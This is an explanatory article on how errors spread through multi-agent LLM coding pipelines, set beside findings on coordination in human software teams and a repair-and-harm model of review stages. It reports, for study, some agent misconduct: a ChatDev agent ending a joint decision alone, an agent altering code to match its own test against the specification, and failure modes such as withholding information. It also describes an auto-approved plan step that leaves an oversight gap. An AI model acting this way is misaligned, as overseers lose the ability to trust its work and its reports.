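# Error propagation and human oversight in multi-agent LLM software pipelines

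## What are multi-agent coding pipelines, and how do they fail?

A multi-agent coding pipeline, or more generally a role-divided pipeline, is a team of AI agents that builds or changes software together. Each agent has a set part of the work, such as planning, writing code, testing, or maintaining one module, and passes its output to the others. Research groups built the first well-known pipelines in 2023, and by 2026 the large commercial coding tools had them too. These pipelines copy the way human programmers divide a project, and they have some of the same problems: details get lost in handoffs, two workers change the same thing, and everyone assumes that someone else has checked. Researchers who study human software teams measure part of this with socio-technical congruence, the share of the needed coordination that actually takes place.

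### From one model to a team

A large language model (LLM) only takes in text and produces text, so it needs other code around it to work on a program. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness writes the prompts, runs tools such as a file editor or a terminal, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and then calls the model again. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness).

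An LLM agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. For example, the model in a coding agent might output a request for a file, which the harness opens and adds to the next prompt. The model then writes a change, and the harness runs the tests and returns the output to the model. The model either writes another change or reports that the task is done.

The model works only from the text it is given, called its context window. In a team, each agent usually has its own window, so one agent's findings reach another only if they are passed on. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The handoff artifact is whatever is passed at that point, such as a plan, a piece of code, a test or a log.

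Coding agents use the ordinary equipment of programmers, and a few terms recur:

- A repository is the store that holds a project's files and their history.
- A commit is one saved set of changes to those files.
- A pull request is a proposal to add some commits to the shared version of the project, which others can read first.
- A merge combines those changes with the shared version.
- A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself and compares the result with the expected one.
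- An integration test runs several pieces together, to see whether they work in combination.

Agents divide the work in three common ways. The oldest is a sequence of roles, and its standard examples are ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from 2023. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes both as simulations of a software company. In ChatDev, agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer discuss what to build, and further pairs of agents then write, review and test the code. MetaGPT relies more on documents. A product manager agent writes the requirements, an architect agent turns them into a design, and engineer agents write code from it.

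In the coordinator form, one agent splits the task, assigns the parts to subordinate agents and collects the results. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the manual for its coding tool Codex, gives a typical example in which a user asks Codex to review a pull request with one agent for security, one for bugs, one for unreliable tests and so on. Codex starts the agents in parallel, waits for all of them and combines their results into one answer. The subordinate agents do not need information about each other.

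In some pipelines, several agents work as peers in a shared repository. They change the same project at the same time, each working on its own piece, so they need to coordinate among themselves through messages or a shared task list.

Most current tools offer the coordinator form. When OpenAI released subagents for general use in March 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) observed that coding agents now widely support the pattern. Peer teams are less settled. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, offers several options. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a subagent does a side task in its own context and returns a summary, while in a "dynamic workflow" a script holds the plan and runs many subagents. Users can also give each session a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, so parallel sessions don't edit the same files.

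Agent teams are the closest thing to peers, though they too have a lead. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the lead creates tasks, and the teammates claim them from a shared list and message each other directly. The feature is experimental and off by default. A new teammate receives the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but none of the lead's conversation with the user. Teammates do not get separate worktrees, so two of them editing the same file can overwrite each other's work. Anthropic therefore tells users to give each teammate different files. For sequential tasks, or work with many dependencies, it recommends a single session or subagents instead. OpenAI similarly suggests using parallel agents for reading, testing and summarizing, and taking more care when several agents edit code at once. Both companies steer customers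 away from using parallel agents on closely interdependent code, which makes up a large part of software.

### One feature request, handoff by handoff

Tawosi, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ALMAS*, describe a pipeline from the bank J.P. Morgan that copies the roles of a human programming team. Their agents first built a small application that displays stock options data, and then received a request for a new feature, a bar chart of average stock prices. In the full design, a request like that passes through these handoffs on its way to merged code:

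1. A person gives the request to the Sprint Agent, which plays product manager.
2. The Summary Agent supplies one-sentence descriptions of every file, class and function, so that the planning agents need not read the code itself.
3. The Sprint Agent breaks the request into sub-tasks, each with a description, an estimate of effort and acceptance criteria (the conditions that the finished work must meet), and passes them to the Supervisor Agent.
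4. The Control Agent searches the summaries for the pieces of code that need changing. The Developer Agent receives the sub-task and that list.
5. The Developer Agent writes the code and unit tests. If a test fails, the error log goes back to the Control Agent, which looks again for the place to change. After a set number of failed attempts a human developer may take over, with a summary of what the agents tried.
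6. The changed code goes to the Peer Agent, which reviews it for function, security and quality.
7. The Peer Agent attaches its report to the pull request, with a recommendation to accept or reject, and a human developer decides whether to merge.

Adding one bar chart therefore takes seven handoffs, not counting repeats. The person who asked for the chart is involved at the start, and a human developer normally comes in only at the end, when an agent's report is already attached to the code. Tawosi and colleagues mention unit tests but no integration test. Their prototype, in which every agent ran on GPT-4o, added the chart, but it lacked the Supervisor Agent, and they left a full evaluation for later. The paper shows clearly where handoffs occur but gives little evidence of how often they go wrong.

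### Errors, misunderstandings and unilateral actions

Three kinds of trouble can enter at these points, and they call for different remedies. Cemri and colleagues have a real case of each.

An error is work that does not meet the agent's own instructions. For example, ChatDev produced a chess program with faults that its reviewing agents should have caught. They checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess. Better tests would have found the problem, and a single agent could have made the same mistake.

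In a misunderstanding, each agent acts reasonably on the information it has but lacks something it needs. In one team that had to log in to an application, the agent that dealt with the application had information about the username format but did not pass it on, the agent in charge did not ask, and the login attempts failed. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports a finer division of such handoff failures, from a system named AgentAsk. The categories, with rough definitions, are data gaps (a missing detail), referential drift (a name that comes to mean something else), signal corruption (content garbled on the way) and capability gaps (work sent to an agent that cannot do it). The bar chart task could easily have a data gap, because "average stock price" does not specify the period for the average. If the Sprint Agent does not specify it either, the Developer Agent has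 to pick one, and the unit tests it writes will probably assume the same period.

A unilateral action is a consequential step that an agent takes without the agreement of those it affects. In a ChatDev run, the agent playing chief product officer ended a discussion on its own, although it was meant to decide jointly with the agent playing chief executive. Its ideas may have been good, and testing the resulting code would not reveal the problem.

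Any of these failures does lasting damage only if it gets past everyone who could have stopped it. An oversight gap is a place where a failure can pass because nobody able to stop it sees it or is responsible for it. Claude Code's agent teams have a small oversight gap. A user can require a teammate to send a plan to the lead for approval before editing anything. According to Anthropic, the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The step is therefore not a review gate, a point at which work stops until a person or a designated agent approves it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, but a person who answers those prompts sees one command at a time and may never have seen the plan behind them.

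### What the MAST study found

The most widely cited evidence on how agent teams fail is the study by Cemri and colleagues, which produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers began with about 150 traces, the stored logs of what the agents in a run wrote and did. Expert readers started without a fixed list of failures. They noted whatever went wrong, grouped similar cases, and rewrote the definitions until they could apply them consistently, ending with 14 failure modes in three groups. The researchers then used a language model to label a much larger collection, which contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks in the latest version of the study.

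They measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human experts reached 0.88. The model reached 0.77 against the human labels, with an accuracy of 94 percent. The kappa is more informative than the accuracy because it corrects for chance agreement. If both figures come from the same comparisons, chance agreement is about 74 percent, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so both labellers usually answer "absent".

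The 0.88 also needs careful interpretation, since it measures agreement among people who had worked out the definitions together. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives an idea of how well other people agree when they use categories derived from MAST. Its three annotators, who all had a software background and some prior practice, chose the main category of each failure from four options. Their agreement was a kappa of 0.62 (Fleiss' version, which allows for more than two raters). The tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but identifying the main failure in a long trace is evidently hard.

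The latest version of the MAST study divides the labels as follows.

| Group | Share of labels | Failure modes, with the share of each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Step repetition 15.7; unaware of when to stop 12.4; disobeying the task specification 11.8; loss of conversation history 2.8; disobeying the role specification 1.5 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Mismatch of reasoning and action 13.2; task derailment 7.4; failure to ask for clarification 6.8; conversation reset 2.2; ignoring another agent's input 1.9; withholding information 0.85 |
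| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification 9.1; no or incomplete verification 8.2; premature termination 6.2 |

Some papers still cite older figures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent, which come from an earlier version with about 200 traces.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous systems, matches the three groups of failures to three places where a check could go, which are the specifications given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the joint work complete. This is a useful way to read the table, but the middle group fits handoffs less well than its name suggests. Its largest mode is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen with only one agent. The modes that clearly concern a handoff (failing to ask,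 failing to share information, and ignoring another agent's input) add up to less than 10 percent of the labels. The true share may be higher, because it is harder to see in a trace what an agent left out than what it wrote.

These percentages are shares of labels, not failure rates, and one run can carry several labels. For example, a run in which an agent repeats a step and a reviewer then approves bad code counts toward two groups. The 23.5 percent therefore does not mean that verification fails in about a quarter of runs, or that better verification would cut failures by a quarter. Successful runs also carry failure labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to its own failed runs, accordingly uses the labels to describe the makeup of the failures and draws no conclusions about their causes. Finding which agent caused a failure, and at which step, is a separate problem called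 failure attribution.

The mix of systems also matters. ChatDev and MetaGPT write programs and HyperAgent repairs existing ones, but AG2 was solving math problems, AppWorld's agents operate simulated everyday apps, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. About a quarter of the traces (400 of 1,642) come from CodeLlama-7B (a small model from 2023) or Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the others come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the models in today's coding tools.

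Failures vary considerably with the choice of model. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that does IT operations, not programming: it diagnoses faults in computer systems. Failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes, against 5.3 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24 percent of its traces and Gemini-3-Flash in none. Some of what MAST counts as failure turned out to be harmless. Over 90 percent of the successful runs with a third model, Kimi-K2, contained repeated steps, and it often makes sense to check the same reading twice when diagnosing a fault. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of a failed run across all three models.

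How a team is built also affects how it fails. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. According to the paper, lost history, conversation resets and step repetition, which make up about a fifth of the MAST labels, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. The claim seems too strong for step repetition, since Sebin and colleagues found so much of it in an agent working alone. Still, a tool that gives every agent a separate context will have a different failure profile from ChatDev's.

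Some of MAST's developers have since moved toward taxonomies built for individual systems. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that a system's failure categories must come from its own traces, because no general list can reflect its particular tools and roles. Its method, AdaMAST, uses models to derive categories from those traces and keeps them only if independent model annotators can apply them consistently to unseen traces. MAST's original 14 failure modes remained a strong baseline in the paper's experiments, which suggests that the kinds of failure carry over to newer systems better than their percentages do.

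## What did research on human software teams find about coordination?

Researchers were studying how people lose information when they divide up programming long before LLM agents existed. The usual starting point is Conway's law, which comes from the programmer Melvin Conway's 1968 argument that an organization's designs copy its communication structure. He reasoned that two parts of a system will fit together only if their designers talk to each other. Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper on the grounds that Conway had not proved his thesis.

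The law also leaves open what goes wrong, and how badly, when the people who build connected parts do not talk. Researchers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, were well placed to study this in the 1990s because the company's projects ran across sites in several countries, and colleagues who depended on each other often worked an ocean apart.

### What distance did to programmers at Lucent

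In *The Geography of Coordination* (1999), Grinter, Herbsleb and Perry compared six of the company's development organizations, mainly through 27 interviews. They found four ways of dividing work between sites. An organization could give each site one area of expertise, one component of the product, or one stage of the process, such as coding or testing. In the fourth arrangement, a central site owned the core of the product and remote sites adapted it for local customers. Most organizations mixed these arrangements, and each one brought some people together but separated others. Agent pipelines mostly divide work by component or by stage.

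Some of the trouble arose at handoffs. An organization that the paper calls Gamma divided work by stage, and its managers had serious problems until the sites agreed on what phrases such as "system verification is ready" meant. One site concluded that handing over any sizeable piece of design or code went badly unless someone went along to demonstrate it.

Dividing work by component also had a weakness. Delta built a network product whose components all worked under a central component, the manager. Each site first tested its own component against the manager. When a test failed, nobody at the site knew the manager well enough to find the cause, and Delta eventually moved this testing to a single place.

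Remote sites also missed the informal talk. People at a main site heard about likely decisions in the corridors before they were official, and could object in time. Staff at small remote sites heard only the final decision and felt constantly surprised. Under every arrangement, people found it hard to learn who knew what. At Beta, newcomers at the central site could spread their questions among many colleagues, but remote developers tended to find one helpful person there and ask that person everything, which seriously slowed some of the central developers. In a case study from the same year, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part of one multi-site project was integration, putting separately built parts together, largely because informal communication had broken down.

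Interviews like these show how distance causes trouble, but not how much. Herbsleb and Mockus provided figures in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (2003), using change records from two Lucent departments, one with sites in Britain, Germany and India and the other with sites in the United States and Ireland. Each record covers one change request, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and shows who opened it, who changed the code and when. They analyzed 2,227 requests from department A and 4,974 from department B, and also surveyed staff in department A.

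| Average | Same site | Across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a change request, department A | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Time to complete a change request, department B | 7 days | 18 days |
| Delays per month while waiting for information or a decision (survey) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Length of such a delay (survey) | 0.9 days | 2.4 days |
| People a respondent deals with in a week (survey) | 16.0 | 4.9 |

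In both departments, requests that crossed sites took about two and a half times as long as requests handled within one site. Survey respondents reported longer delays across sites, but not more of them.

The statistical model suggested that the extra days came from involving more people rather than from slow long-distance conversation. Cross-site requests involved more people than similar local ones, and requests with more people took longer. Once Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for the size of a change, the number of modules it touched and the number of people who worked on it, whether the request crossed sites no longer made a significant difference. The result held when they left out requests handled by one person, which are always local. It also held in department B, whose data they analyzed only after finishing the work on department A, so they could not have fitted their explanation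 to it. The evidence is unusually good for this field, but it is still a correlation, and a request delayed for some other reason has more time to involve extra people. Herbsleb (2016), in *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, a retrospective on this research, still calls the number of people a powerful predictor of delay.

The survey gives some hints about why distance would bring in more people. Respondents lost more time working out whom to contact at other sites, and picked up less useful information from casual conversation with colleagues there. They did not report more disagreement about priorities. They said that they helped distant colleagues with heavy workloads as much as local ones, but that distant colleagues helped them less, which is unlikely to be true for everyone. Herbsleb and Mockus offer two explanations, which they describe as speculative. A programmer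 who cannot find the right expert may recruit several people who each know part of the answer, and sites unaware of each other's work may make conflicting changes that more people then have to sort out.

In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Windows Vista components built at one site with components built across several, and found a negligible difference in failures after release. Distance therefore seems to be a poor measure of bad coordination, since programmers on different continents may have nothing to discuss and programmers in the same room may not know that the code they are changing has to work together.

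### How to calculate socio-technical congruence

Socio-technical congruence addresses this problem by using a project's own records to identify which people need to coordinate. Marcelo Cataldo, Herbsleb and their colleagues developed the measure in the 2000s. Cataldo and Herbsleb's 2013 paper, *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, contains the fullest test of it. Calculating the measure requires four matrices.

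The first is the task-assignment matrix, TA, which records who changed which file. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on a program with three files: prices, chart and export. Ana changes prices, Ben changes prices and chart, and Chloe changes export. With the files in that order, Ana's row in TA is (1, 0, 0), Ben's is (1, 1, 0) and Chloe's is (0, 0, 1).

The second is the task-dependency matrix, TD, which records how often each pair of files changed together in earlier change requests. If two files often change together, a new change to one probably affects the other, even if neither refers to the other in its code. The researchers had found in earlier work that this history predicted coordination needs better than explicit references between files. In the example, TD is as follows, where the diagonal gives the total number of times each file changed.

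| TD | prices | chart | export |
|---|---|---|---|
| **prices** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **chart** | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| **export** | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The third matrix, CR, gives the coordination requirements, the pairs of people who need to coordinate because the code they change is interdependent:

CR = TA × TD × transpose(TA)

The transpose is TA with its rows and columns swapped. For any two developers, the multiplication takes every pairing of a file that the first one changed with a file that the second one changed, and adds up the TD counts:

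- Ana and Ben: prices with prices (5) plus prices with chart (2) gives 7.
- Ben and Chloe: prices with export (0) plus chart with export (3) gives 3.
- Ana and Chloe: prices with export gives 0.

Two pairs therefore need to coordinate. The fourth matrix, CA, records who actually did. Suppose that Ana discussed the work with Ben and also with Chloe, but Ben and Chloe never spoke. The formula is

congruence = (number of cells that are nonzero in both CR and CA) / (number of cells that are nonzero in CR)

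leaving out the diagonal, which pairs each developer with himself or herself. Each pair fills two cells, so the result is 2/4, or 1/2. Ana's conversation with Chloe adds nothing, because their files have no history of changing together. The unmet requirement is between Ben and Chloe. If Ben changes the chart's data format, Chloe's export may stop working, and she has had no warning.

Cataldo and Herbsleb illustrate congruence by location with three developers who all depend on one another, one of whom works at a different site. They give the congruence as 0.66, but only one of the three pairs shares a site, so the formula gives 1/3.

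The example also shows that the measure leaves out a lot. It counts a requirement of 7 the same as a requirement of 3, and it counts a conversation even if nobody mentioned the file that mattered. TD is based on past changes, so it doesn't include a dependency that is new this week.

### Congruence and failures at two companies

Cataldo and Herbsleb applied the measure to two very different commercial projects. Project A was a young company's data storage system, and project B was software built into cars, from an established organization with strict procedures.

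| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 114 | 380 |
| Teams and sites | 8 teams at 3 sites in North America | 37 teams at 8 sites in Europe and India |
| Period covered | 39 months | 65 months |
| Lowest and highest structural congruence | 0.156 and 0.421 | 0.009 and 0.891 |
| Fall in estimated failure probability from lowest to highest | 18.6% | 7.6% |

The failures in question are failures of individual files. A file counted as faulty if someone had to change it to fix a field defect. For project A that meant a defect reported after release. Carmakers test heavily to avoid recalls, so few defects reach customers, and for project B the researchers counted defects from integration and system testing instead. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several variables at once:

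P(faulty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a property of the file, and each b is a weight that the fitting procedure chooses. One group of properties measured congruence. The others were controls, including the file's size, how much people had changed it, its dependencies on other files, and how central its developers were in the network of coordination requirements. Cataldo and Herbsleb calculated the percentages in the table by holding the controls at their averages and raising congruence from its lowest observed value to its highest. The percentages appear to be relative, because elsewhere the paper describes a fall in probability from 0.88 to 0.25 as a 71.6 percent reduction.

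The effect per unit of congruence was roughly eight times as large in project A as in project B, because project A had a larger fall over a much narrower range of congruence. Cataldo and Herbsleb conclude that congruence matters in both settings but probably more where products and procedures are new. With one project of each kind, the difference could have other causes. In both projects, congruence mattered much less than one of the controls, the degree to which a file's neighbors in the dependency network also depended on one another. Moving that control from its lowest to its highest value went with a 71.6 percent fall in project A and a 90.4 percent fall in project B.

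"Structural" congruence counts two people as coordinating if they belong to the same formal team, whether or not they ever discussed the change. The 18.6 and 7.6 percent figures therefore suggest that files fail less often when the people whose work on them is interdependent are on the same team. This could be because teammates talk, or because changes that cut across many teams are harder in ways the controls did not capture.

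In project A, the researchers identified who had commented on the same change request, and three raters read the project's chat logs to find out who had discussed it. Congruence by either measure was also associated with fewer faulty files. Working at the same site had a significant effect on failures only in project B.

Change requests also took less time to complete when congruence was higher. Each measure of congruence had a small effect, but together they ranked second among the factors that shortened completion time in project A and third in project B, behind various kinds of experience.

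### No effect in 25 open-source projects

The main evidence on the other side is Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, who examined 25 large open-source projects, among them the widely used data systems Hadoop, Cassandra and Spark. They divided each project's history into three-month periods and searched each period for two patterns. In one, two developers changed the same file. In the other, they changed two files that depended on each other. A pattern counted as a match (M) if the two had communicated, and as a mismatch (AM) if they had not. One of the study's two measures is

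r = 2 × (AM − M) / (AM + M)

which runs from −2, when everyone who needed to communicate did, to 2, when nobody did. It is a rescaled version of the same idea as congruence. If half of the patterns are matches, r is 0.

Mauerer and colleagues took data on communication from mailing lists and issue trackers (public lists of bugs and tasks). They defined dependency in three ways: files that changed together, files whose code referred to each other, and files with similar wording. They measured outcomes by bugs per line of code and by churn, the amount of code that people rewrite. They used several kinds of regression, including some that allowed for curved relationships.

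Throughout, congruence rarely made up more than 10 percent of the total weight of the factors in a model, and often less than 5 percent. More congruence went with fewer bugs in one period and more bugs in another. Lines of code and number of developers were the factors that consistently mattered. The researchers also compared congruence in one period with bugs in the next and found no substantial delayed effect. The patterns were not noise, since their numbers differed greatly from those in randomly rewired versions of the same networks. Mauerer and colleagues advise managers not to spend much time optimizing communication structures to reduce bugs and churn, and suggest better testing, tools and coding practices instead.

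### Why do the studies disagree?

Mauerer and colleagues think the disagreement is mostly about interpretation. They cite an earlier study by Cataldo and colleagues, which modeled the time taken to complete change requests. Structural congruence had a coefficient of −0.05 in that model, compared with 0.31 for the size of the change and −0.4 for its priority. They argue that the effect may be real but too small to justify reorganizing a company. This is a reasonable reading of project B, where moving across almost the whole possible range of congruence lowered the estimated failure probability by only 7.6 percent. It fits project A less well, and the coefficients come from a model of completion time, not failures. A small effect also would not explain why the direction keeps changing in the open-source data.

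How each study measured coordination probably explains more. Sharing a team covers every channel that teammates have, including meetings and chance conversations, whereas mailing lists and issue trackers contain only what people wrote there. In HBase, one of the open-source projects, the median r was 2, the worst possible value, so at least half of the files had no matching communication. The mean was 1.6, which corresponds to an average match of about 10 percent. An effect is harder to detect when so many files have the worst value.

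Mauerer and colleagues consider it implausible that open-source developers communicate much in private, and their results changed little when they added issue trackers to the email data. But *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development* (Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar, 2012) describes a similar problem in a study by Kwan and colleagues. They found little relation in a distributed project between congruence and whether most builds (attempts to assemble the program from its parts) succeeded, and they attributed this to developers coordinating by means other than direct communication. Measurement cannot fully explain the different results, however, because comments on change requests are much like comments in an issue tracker, and in project A they were associated with fewer failures.

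Companies assign people to teams and components, while open-source contributors largely choose their own work, and this difference could also affect the results. Even so, the findings do not differ consistently between the two settings. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite a study by Wagstrom and colleagues in which congruence was associated with better individual performance in open-source projects, and the negligible effect of distance on Windows Vista comes from a company. Mauerer and colleagues regard the distinction as a minor threat to their conclusions because companies now use many open-source methods.

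Differences in the controls may have received too little attention. Mauerer and colleagues included the number of developers who worked on a file, which was one of their two strongest factors. Cataldo and Herbsleb's failure model did not include it, although their measure of how central a file's developers were may capture part of it. A file that many people change will tend to have more unmet coordination requirements and more bugs, so leaving the number of people out of the model could make congruence appear to matter more than it does. In the Lucent study, the effect of distance similarly disappeared once the model included the number of people. But if bad coordination draws in extra people, controlling for their number hides part of the damage. Adding the number of developers to the two companies' data, and team membership to open-source data where it exists, would help to settle this.

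Keeping interdependent work within one team probably prevents some failures, at least in some companies. The evidence that more conversation between the right people prevents bugs is weaker, and there is no good basis for using a project's congruence score to predict its quality.

### Coordination requirements change from month to month

Calculating who needs to coordinate is useful even if the final score predicts little. When Cataldo and Herbsleb repeated the calculation for every month of their two projects, the results kept changing. The average developer in project A had 27.2 coordination requirements in a month, of which 2.9 had not existed the month before. In project B the figures were 25.8 and 5.3. In some months more than 30 percent of the requirements were new, and many of the new ones were with people in other teams.

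Formal teams did not keep up with new dependencies between components that had originally belonged to different teams, so structural congruence fell over time in both projects. In project A, 18 developers made half of all changes. Their work increasingly crossed team boundaries, and they gradually became good at reaching the right people through chat and comments on change requests. The other developers never reached high congruence through those channels.

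This is a problem for any plan that fixes at the start who will talk to whom, including the division of roles in an agent pipeline. It also suggests that the measure would be more useful as a regularly updated list of people who need to talk. In the example above, knowing that Ben and Chloe need to talk would help a manager more than the figure 1/2.

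## How does one agent's error reach the finished software?

The simplest way to estimate a pipeline's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its stages. If five agents work in sequence, each gets its part right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Ten such agents would all succeed about 60 percent of the time.

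In *AgentForge*, Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026) use this product rule to compare a pipeline with a single agent that does the whole programming task. If the stages fail with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, one pass through the pipeline succeeds with probability (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ). Dividing the task helps only if this probability is higher than the single agent's success rate. To match a single agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, each of five stages would have to succeed 95.6 percent of the time. Kumar and colleagues argue that specialized agents can reach such rates because each has a narrower job.

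The rule treats every mistake as final, but their pipeline has stages for undoing them. A tester agent writes tests for the new code and the system runs them. If any fail, a debugger agent gets the error output and up to three attempts at a fix. Later stages can also introduce errors. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes an agent building mail software that reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written itself, even though this contradicted the specification in its workspace.

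Errors are also correlated. As in the bar chart example, an agent's tests will probably share the mistaken assumptions in its code and therefore pass. Two agents that run on the same model may also miss the same errors.

The product rule can greatly underestimate how many tasks an agent completes. Zeng and colleagues' benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and every step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8 percent of the steps and completed 18.5 percent of the tasks. Under the product rule, it would complete about 1 percent of tasks with eight steps, the median length, and only 6 percent even if every task had five. Successes cluster within tasks, because a model that can do one step of a task can often do the others. The benchmark tests a single agent, but the code passes from step to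 step much as it would between agents.

### Repair and harm

A better model needs two numbers for each stage. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong inputs that the stage turns into right outputs, and the harm rate, h, is the share of right inputs that it turns into wrong outputs. Suppose the work is correct with probability q when it arrives. It leaves correct if it was right and the stage did not spoil it, which has probability q(1 − h), or if it was wrong and the stage repaired it, which has probability (1 − q)r. Adding these gives

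q′ = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)r

With r = 0 this is the product rule again. Subtracting q from both sides gives the change that the stage makes:

q′ − q = (1 − q)r − qh

The stage therefore helps only if (1 − q)r is greater than qh. If 80 percent of the work is right on arrival, the repair rate must be more than four times the harm rate, because the reviewer has four times as many chances to do harm as to repair. At 95 percent, it must be more than 19 times the harm rate. A review stage that improves a weak coder's work can thus become harmful when someone upgrades the coding model.

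If the work passes through many stages with the same r and h, q approaches the value at which repairs and harm balance. Setting q′ equal to q gives

q* = r / (r + h)

Each stage multiplies the distance from this limit by (1 − r − h), so after enough stages the quality of the original work makes almost no difference.

Two hypothetical chains illustrate this. In one, each stage has a tester and a debugger. The tester catches half of the faulty code and the debugger fixes four-fifths of what the tester catches, so r is 0.40. The tester also wrongly flags a tenth of the correct code, and the debugger breaks half of that, so h is 0.05. In the other chain, each stage is a critic that rewrites code without running it. It fixes a fifth of the faulty code and breaks a tenth of the correct code.

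| Percent correct | At the start | After 1 stage | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester and debugger (r = 0.40, h = 0.05) | 80.0 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Critic (r = 0.20, h = 0.10) | 80.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 66.7 |

The critic fixes faulty code at twice the rate at which it breaks good code, but it still lowers the share of correct code at every stage because it receives more than twice as much good code as faulty code. If the coder had been right only half the time, the same critic would have raised that share from 50 to 55 percent.

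A shared blind spot breaks the assumption that r stays the same. Suppose the tester and debugger repair 40 percent of errors because those are the only errors they can detect. The first pass fixes all of those, so an identical second pass repairs nothing but can still break good code. The share of correct work rises from 80 to 84 percent, then falls to 79.8, slightly worse than with no checking at all. More review by the same model can therefore help much less than the formula suggests.

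The model also covers only one piece of work moving through a linear pipeline, and treats that work as either right or wrong. It omits semantic conflicts, in which two changes are each correct alone but fail when combined.

Zeng and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of both rates for current models. Across all nine models, a step passed 70.2 percent of the time after a passed step and 14.1 percent of the time after a failed one. This gives h = 0.298 and r = 0.141, for a limit of about 32 percent. The measured share of passed steps fell from 40.7 percent in the first fifth of a task to 27.8 percent in the last fifth. With these rates, the share should fall but not below 32 percent, so the later steps were probably harder as well. The pooled rates also mix strong models with weak ones and easy tasks with hard ones. A weak model on a hard task will fail two steps in a row even if the first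 failure did not cause the second. Separating these effects would require a comparison in which each step starts from a correct solution, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

The terms repair and harm come from Barrak's (2025) *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. In its experiment, a planner model proposed an answer to a question, and an executor received the question and the planner's answer and gave its own. A critic then received both answers and gave the final one. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of multiple-choice questions: 127 on programming (PythonIO), 283 on logic (LogiQA) and 263 from standardized exams (AGIEval).

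When the final answer was wrong, a simple rule located the origin of the error:

1. If the executor was right and the critic wrong, the error began with the critic.
2. Otherwise, if the planner was right and the executor wrong, it began with the executor.
3. Otherwise, it began with the planner.

The rule works only when the correct answer is known, which it is not in a working pipeline. It also attributes the failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, even if the executor rejected the planner's answer and made a different mistake. Barrak concludes that most unrecovered failures begin with the planner, but this follows partly from the rule. The "planner" also answered the whole question instead of planning the other agents' work, so the result is weak evidence about planning in software.

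Barrak ran each arrangement in two ways. The simple pipeline passed on the question and a one-letter answer. The "accountable" pipeline used a fixed format for handoffs and recorded what each stage did. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses.

| Planner, executor, critic | Questions | Simple (% correct) | Structured (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Claude, Claude | PythonIO | 61.42 | 97.64 |
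| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | PythonIO | 71.65 | 99.21 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | AGIEval | 57.41 | 77.19 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | PythonIO | 99.21 | 98.43 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | AGIEval | 88.97 | 86.69 |

Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. The largest loss was 2.28 points.

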